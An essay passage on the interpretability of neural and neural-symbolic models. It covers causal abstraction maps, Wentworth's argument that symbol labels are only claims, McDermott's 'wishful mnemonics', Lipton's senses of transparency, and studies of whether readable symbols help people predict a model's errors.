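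Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can take any form. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that every layer has states leading to each possible output, and that the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, a perfect map exists between the network and any algorithm that solves the same task, provided the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. Roughly, the hidden state still identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the variable itself and then produce a new state that leads to the required answer. Powerful probes have the same problem.

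They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they can't do the task. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden state, accuracy came close to 100% only after full training.

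The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. On a simpler task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that first copies part of the input, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they used.

DISCOVER avoids much of the problem because its formula is so restricted. Once someone has chosen the roles, the formula can only add up filler–role pairs and apply one linear transformation. It can't compute an algorithm's variables by itself, and it fails when the roles are wrong, as it did with left-to-right roles for list reversal. The interventions are also a more independent test than those in the mango task. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make interventions succeed, whereas McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula only to reproduce the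 network's vectors and then tried the interventions. The unseen pairs add a test on new inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear form, and they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. If GPT-OSS encodes part of a problem in a way that no sum of filler–role pairs can express, DISCOVER will miss it. A more flexible formula might capture that part, but a good fit would be weaker evidence that the network itself has that structure.

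## Whether learned symbols are easier to understand than a neural network

In DISCOVER, researchers choose names for the roles in a network and then test whether the roles fit. Designers of neural-symbolic models, by contrast, usually name each symbol before training, and the name stays the same whatever training does to the symbol. John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that these names are a large part of why symbolic models look easier to understand than neural networks.

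### Names that promise more than the code

The worry goes back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that a researcher who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it does some part of understanding (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Renaming the loop doesn't change how the program runs, so any belief that disappears was based on the name.

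McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program might store "happiness is a state of mind" as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the entry looks much less like knowledge. *Truly Part of You* proposes a stricter version, in which someone replaces every name and another person tries to work out what the symbols meant. Nobody could tell that G1071(G1072, G1073) is about happiness.

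Some rules would let a person recover the names of their symbols. If someone replaced the ten digits in an adder's table of sums with random strings, only one string would give itself when added to itself, so it must be 0. Only one would produce all the other nonzero digits by repeated addition, so it must be 1, and the rest follow from there. In Sudoku, the digits are interchangeable, so a person couldn't recover their names from the rules. Even the adder's table only shows what each string means in the rule, and a network can still assign the string for 4 to pictures of a 3.

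Marconato and colleagues describe the same mismatch in current models, where the rules name the symbols but the symbols' meaning depends on training. Mitchell finds wishful names in tests too. Researchers name benchmarks after skills such as reading comprehension, but machines can score well on them through statistical shortcuts without having the skill.

### A causal model without its labels

Wentworth's example is a small Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link. The season affects how much it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. With neutral names, the model is

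*P*(G1) · *P*(G2 | G1) · *P*(G3 | G1) · *P*(G4 | G2, G3) · *P*(G5 | G4)

where *P*(G2 | G1) is the probability of G2 given G1. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe something else entirely:

| Symbol | Sidewalk model | Sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | season | season |
| G2 | sprinkler | room temperature |
| G3 | rain | exercise |
| G4 | wet sidewalk | sleep quality |
| G5 | slippery sidewalk | productivity the next day |

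He accepts that a causal model isn't meant to connect "sprinkler" to real sprinklers. But in his view, interpretability is about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. If researchers find a neuron that reliably responds to trees, they have learned what that neuron means. To learn the same about a node labelled "tree", they would have to ignore the label and do the same work. He concludes that people are "no more (or less) able" to check the node than the neuron. He even suggests that deep learning's success is lucky, because unlabelled networks at least make it obvious that we don't understand them.

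When a model learns its symbols end to end, a symbol's label is a claim about which inputs activate it. In a trained adder, for example, someone has to check that images of 4s activate the symbol labeled "4". Correct answers aren't always enough to show this, because for some rules a model can get every answer right with the wrong symbols.

The symbols in a symbolic bottleneck are easier to check than the neurons in an ordinary network. In an ordinary network, researchers first have to find which neurons, or combinations of neurons, are worth testing, and they can't easily tell when they have found them all. A model that adds the digits in images has ten symbols per image, and its answer depends only on their scores. Leakage reduces this advantage, because a symbol's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe, but the designer still knows where to look.

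### How much difference labels and size make

Some people who replied to Wentworth pointed out that many symbols get their meaning from engineering. A program can look up the season in a calendar and read the sprinkler's state from a sensor on the valve. Wentworth answered that this comparison is unfair because nobody can hand-write a system that does what deep learning does. Once a system has to learn its own structure, engineering no longer fixes what the names mean. For example, a trained network may learn to overrule the valve sensor when other evidence suggests the sensor is broken. This could make the network more accurate, but "sprinkler" would no longer mean what the sensor reports, and it might be hard to find out when the two differ.

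As one reply noted, the names can also be trusted when they come with the data, so Wentworth's objection is weak when applied to the rules extracted from Neural-LP and DRUM.

Another reply distinguished systems trained end to end from systems whose parts each learn a job that people have defined. Wentworth agreed that people could understand a somewhat larger system of the second kind, but he thought the central problem stayed the same. In neural module networks, which are of the second kind, training the find and filter modules on their own jobs improved their module-wise faithfulness but left it far from perfect.

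Steven Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought his post's title was too strong. Suppose deep learning needs *N* unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs *M*. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is easier to interpret, since a person can study five numbers and name them. If *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion, the program still has a thousand times fewer parameters, but nobody can interpret either. Byrnes suggested a milder claim, that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Another commenter doubted that *M* would be much smaller than *N* unless the process is simple or the data are too noisy to support a detailed model.

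A researcher in probabilistic programming gave a different argument for learned programs. People design the language in which the system searches, so every program it finds is made of parts with a readable structure. Byrnes accepted this for a small model of handwritten characters but doubted it for a model of the whole world, which would have to include everything from the colour of tyres to which inequality to try on a mathematical problem. Nobody knows how to give English names to all the heuristics such a model would need. The same problem appears on a small scale in GLIDR's numbered relation for handwritten digits.

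Defenders of large symbolic models cited the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which are too complex for any one person to understand but still far more readable than a trained network. These examples show that a huge symbolic system can still be readable. But people wrote them piece by piece, so they are weak evidence about how readable a learned symbolic system of that size would be.

A commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels and called it interpretable, because anyone can see that it will fail in a leafless forest. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, because it doesn't detect trees. The rule is readable but its label, "tree", is false, so relabeling it "green pixels" would settle most of the disagreement.

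### Whether structure helps without grounding

David Krueger and Wentworth discussed the issue again in October 2022, after Krueger questioned whether taking neural networks apart is better than engineering understandable systems from the start. Krueger compared a neural network to an elephant and an engineered system to a car. Wentworth replied that symbolic methods lack the crucial part, a way to give their symbols meaning, so he compared them to two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises rather than to a broken car that could be repaired.

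Krueger answered that Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to much of interpretability research, which studies how a model uses its concepts in a larger algorithm. He added that symbolic methods can force a system to have useful properties, such as separate modules. Wentworth partly agreed, but saw limited use in separate modules if nobody reliably knows what the symbols passed between them mean. He supported building readable logic on top of neural networks if researchers first use interpretability to find the right internal structures to connect to the symbols.

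Krueger objected that the claim is true by definition if "interpretability" just means good grounding. If it means reverse-engineering the network, Krueger doubted the claim, because people could also gain confidence in the symbols through experiments or a better understanding of training.

Wentworth is right that someone has to establish what the symbols mean, but as Krueger argues, reverse-engineering the network is not the only way to do it. In digit addition, for some networks and training sets, a proof shows that the network must identify the digits correctly to get every sum right, so nobody has to inspect its neurons. No comparable proof is available for real driving images.

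Knowing a model's structure also has some value before anyone knows what its symbols mean. Another participant in the earlier discussion argued that it would be a major advance to discover that a neural network performs Bayesian inference on some large hidden diagram, even if nobody could yet read the diagram. Someone who designs a system to work this way knows its structure from the start.

### Simulation, parts and training

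These disputes are partly about the word "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several things that people mean when they call a model transparent. The last column of the table applies his terms to the digit adder:

| Sense of transparency | What it requires | What the digit adder offers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | Only the addition |
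| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | The rule, and the digits once someone has checked them, but not the image network's weights |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training method well enough to prove what it will do | Very little |

Wentworth's argument is about decomposability. A person can still calculate the probability of G5 by hand after "sprinkler" is renamed G2, so the anonymous model is as easy to simulate as the labelled one.

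Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency is a linear model, for which people can prove that training converges to a unique solution. An adder trained on only a few sums may have several solutions with a perfect score, and even when there is only one, training isn't guaranteed to find it. A symbolic bottleneck therefore doesn't make the learning process transparent, although the designer can sometimes prove what a perfect score would imply.

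When the symbols are sound, decomposability can help people spot bad rules. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because such patients in the training data had received more aggressive treatment. Hospitals that used the model to decide whom to treat first could deny asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk. A doctor who sees "asthma lowers the risk" as a separate rule can object to it.

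People can misread even a well-named part of a model if they look at it alone. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weakened immunity. Similarly, in a concept model with a linear final layer, adding one concept can reverse the apparent effect of another, even if both scores are perfectly accurate.

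### Too many steps to follow

Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, since a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the length of one calculation. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have 2²⁰ endings, slightly more than a million. A person can follow the 20 answers that led to one decision but can't take in the whole tree, so they may have little idea what it will do with the next case.

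A solver's answer may not have even one short chain of reasoning behind it. Marra and colleagues mention solvers that reason about millions of variables, which no person can do. When such a solver reports that a set of formulas has no solution, its proof has to rule out every possible assignment and can be extremely long. At one second per step, a proof of a million steps would take more than 11 days to read without a break. In systems such as LINC, the answer "true" depends on a proof of this kind. Their test problems are short enough for a person to follow the proof, but the method does not limit a proof's length.

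A second program can check every step of a long proof. This gives people a good reason to trust the result, but they still won't know why it is true in the way they know why 3 + 5 is 8.

Good labels don't solve the problem of size either. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post imagined converting a neural network into a billion-node diagram with every node correctly described. He guessed that this would cover 0.1% to 0.5% of the distance to trusting such a model with critical decisions. Whatever the exact figure, his reasoning is sound, because nobody could keep a billion descriptions in mind.

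### Recent positions on hybrid models

Marra and colleagues claim that neural-symbolic models are typically interpretable by design. Given these two objections, that claim holds only if the reasoning is short enough to follow and the symbols' learned meanings match their labels. People can then trace a prediction to its symbols, correct an error and perhaps fine-tune the model so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

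Their second condition also covers how the model uses a symbol after producing it. Suppose a later stage receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability of both is 0.14, but a neural network could learn to return some other number between 0 and 1. It would then not be treating its inputs as probabilities, even though they are labelled that way. A fixed program avoids this problem, but a trained final layer may not. Since training largely determines whether the meanings match, calling a model interpretable "by design" overstates the case if it learned its symbols from answers alone. Its design makes interpretability possible, but someone still has to check the trained model.

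Yang wants to extend symbolic checkpoints to large language models, especially agents whose actions are hard to reverse. His example is a model that handles a customer's refund request and exposes the refund amount as a checkpoint, so the company can inspect and change it before paying. He argues that explanations produced afterwards come too late for this, and that a single checkpoint can't show which step caused a bad result. But he doesn't ask for the whole model to be readable, because networks store concepts in many overlapping directions. If every concept needed a direction that didn't overlap with any other, a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B could hold only 4,096 concepts.

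The refund amount is a good checkpoint because its meaning doesn't depend on training. If the company pays whatever number appears there, that number is the refund. But the network would have to infer an earlier checkpoint, such as "the item arrived damaged", from the customer's message, and it could be wrong. Yang's definition requires that people can understand a checkpoint and that changing it affects what follows. It should also require evidence that the checkpoint's value is true.

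Yang acknowledges that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose language model. The Cyc project has tried to write one by hand since the 1980s. Yang proposes merging existing symbolic systems using data, but a partly learned vocabulary would need the checks that Wentworth describes.

Lappin (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, is more sceptical about what he calls injective models, in which designers build symbolic structure into the network or its training data. Adding grammatical trees to the language model BERT, for example, usually raised accuracy by only 1 to 2%. Lappin considers the claim that such models are more transparent "open to question", since they still compute their vectors with non-linear functions. But non-linearity alone does not make a model hard to understand. The Deep Concept Reasoner's final rule takes the smallest of several numbers,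 which is also non-linear, and people can easily follow it. The stronger objection is that nobody can say what the individual vectors mean.

Lappin is more hopeful about federative models, in which a network and a symbolic reasoner work separately and communicate through an interface. In one of his examples, a network recognizes features in images, an interface labels them, and a logic program learns explicit rules from the labels. Lappin sees this as a possible route to greater transparency but calls the overall advantage of federative models a conjecture. Separation keeps the rules readable, but the labels can still be wrong. DeepProbLog also keeps its program separate from its network, and it still learned to misread digits.

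### Using the symbols to predict errors

If readable symbols help people understand a model, people who see them should be better at telling when the model is wrong. Hu and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* by comparing their module network with MAC, another model that answers questions about images in several steps. Evaluators saw 200 worked examples from each model and judged whether the reasoning steps were clear. In a separate task, they saw 100 examples where the model had succeeded and 100 where it had failed, and had to say which were which.

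The two tasks measure different things. A sequence of steps called "find" and "count" can seem clear because of its names, as McDermott warned. To predict failures, an evaluator has to get information from the steps themselves. Half of the examples were failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 200 independent judgements, a score would need to reach about 57% to be clearly better than chance.

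A model's answers are easiest to predict when its rule is fixed and correct. Chen and colleagues tested their logic circuit by giving it the true concepts and then flipping each one at random with a chosen probability. Without flips, every answer was right. A wrong answer must therefore come from a misread concept, and an evaluator who finds every concept correct can safely predict a correct answer.

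An evaluator who finds a wrong symbol can't be as sure that the answer is wrong. Suppose a circuit computes the exclusive-or of ten bits, and a network misreads each bit independently 5% of the time. All ten bits are right in about 60% of cases. But an even number of errors cancels out, so the answer is right in about 67% of cases, and roughly one correct answer in nine comes from wrong symbols. Stein and colleagues found another kind of harmless error in scenes of simple objects, where a model misjudged the size of an object that the program ignored. To predict whether the model will succeed, a person has to check the symbols and work through the rule.

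More recent studies, such as those of *ViUniT*'s programs and Scallop's leaf descriptions, asked people to judge the programs or symbols themselves, and the judges often disagreed. Hu and colleagues' prediction task avoids this problem because the researchers already know whether the model answered correctly.
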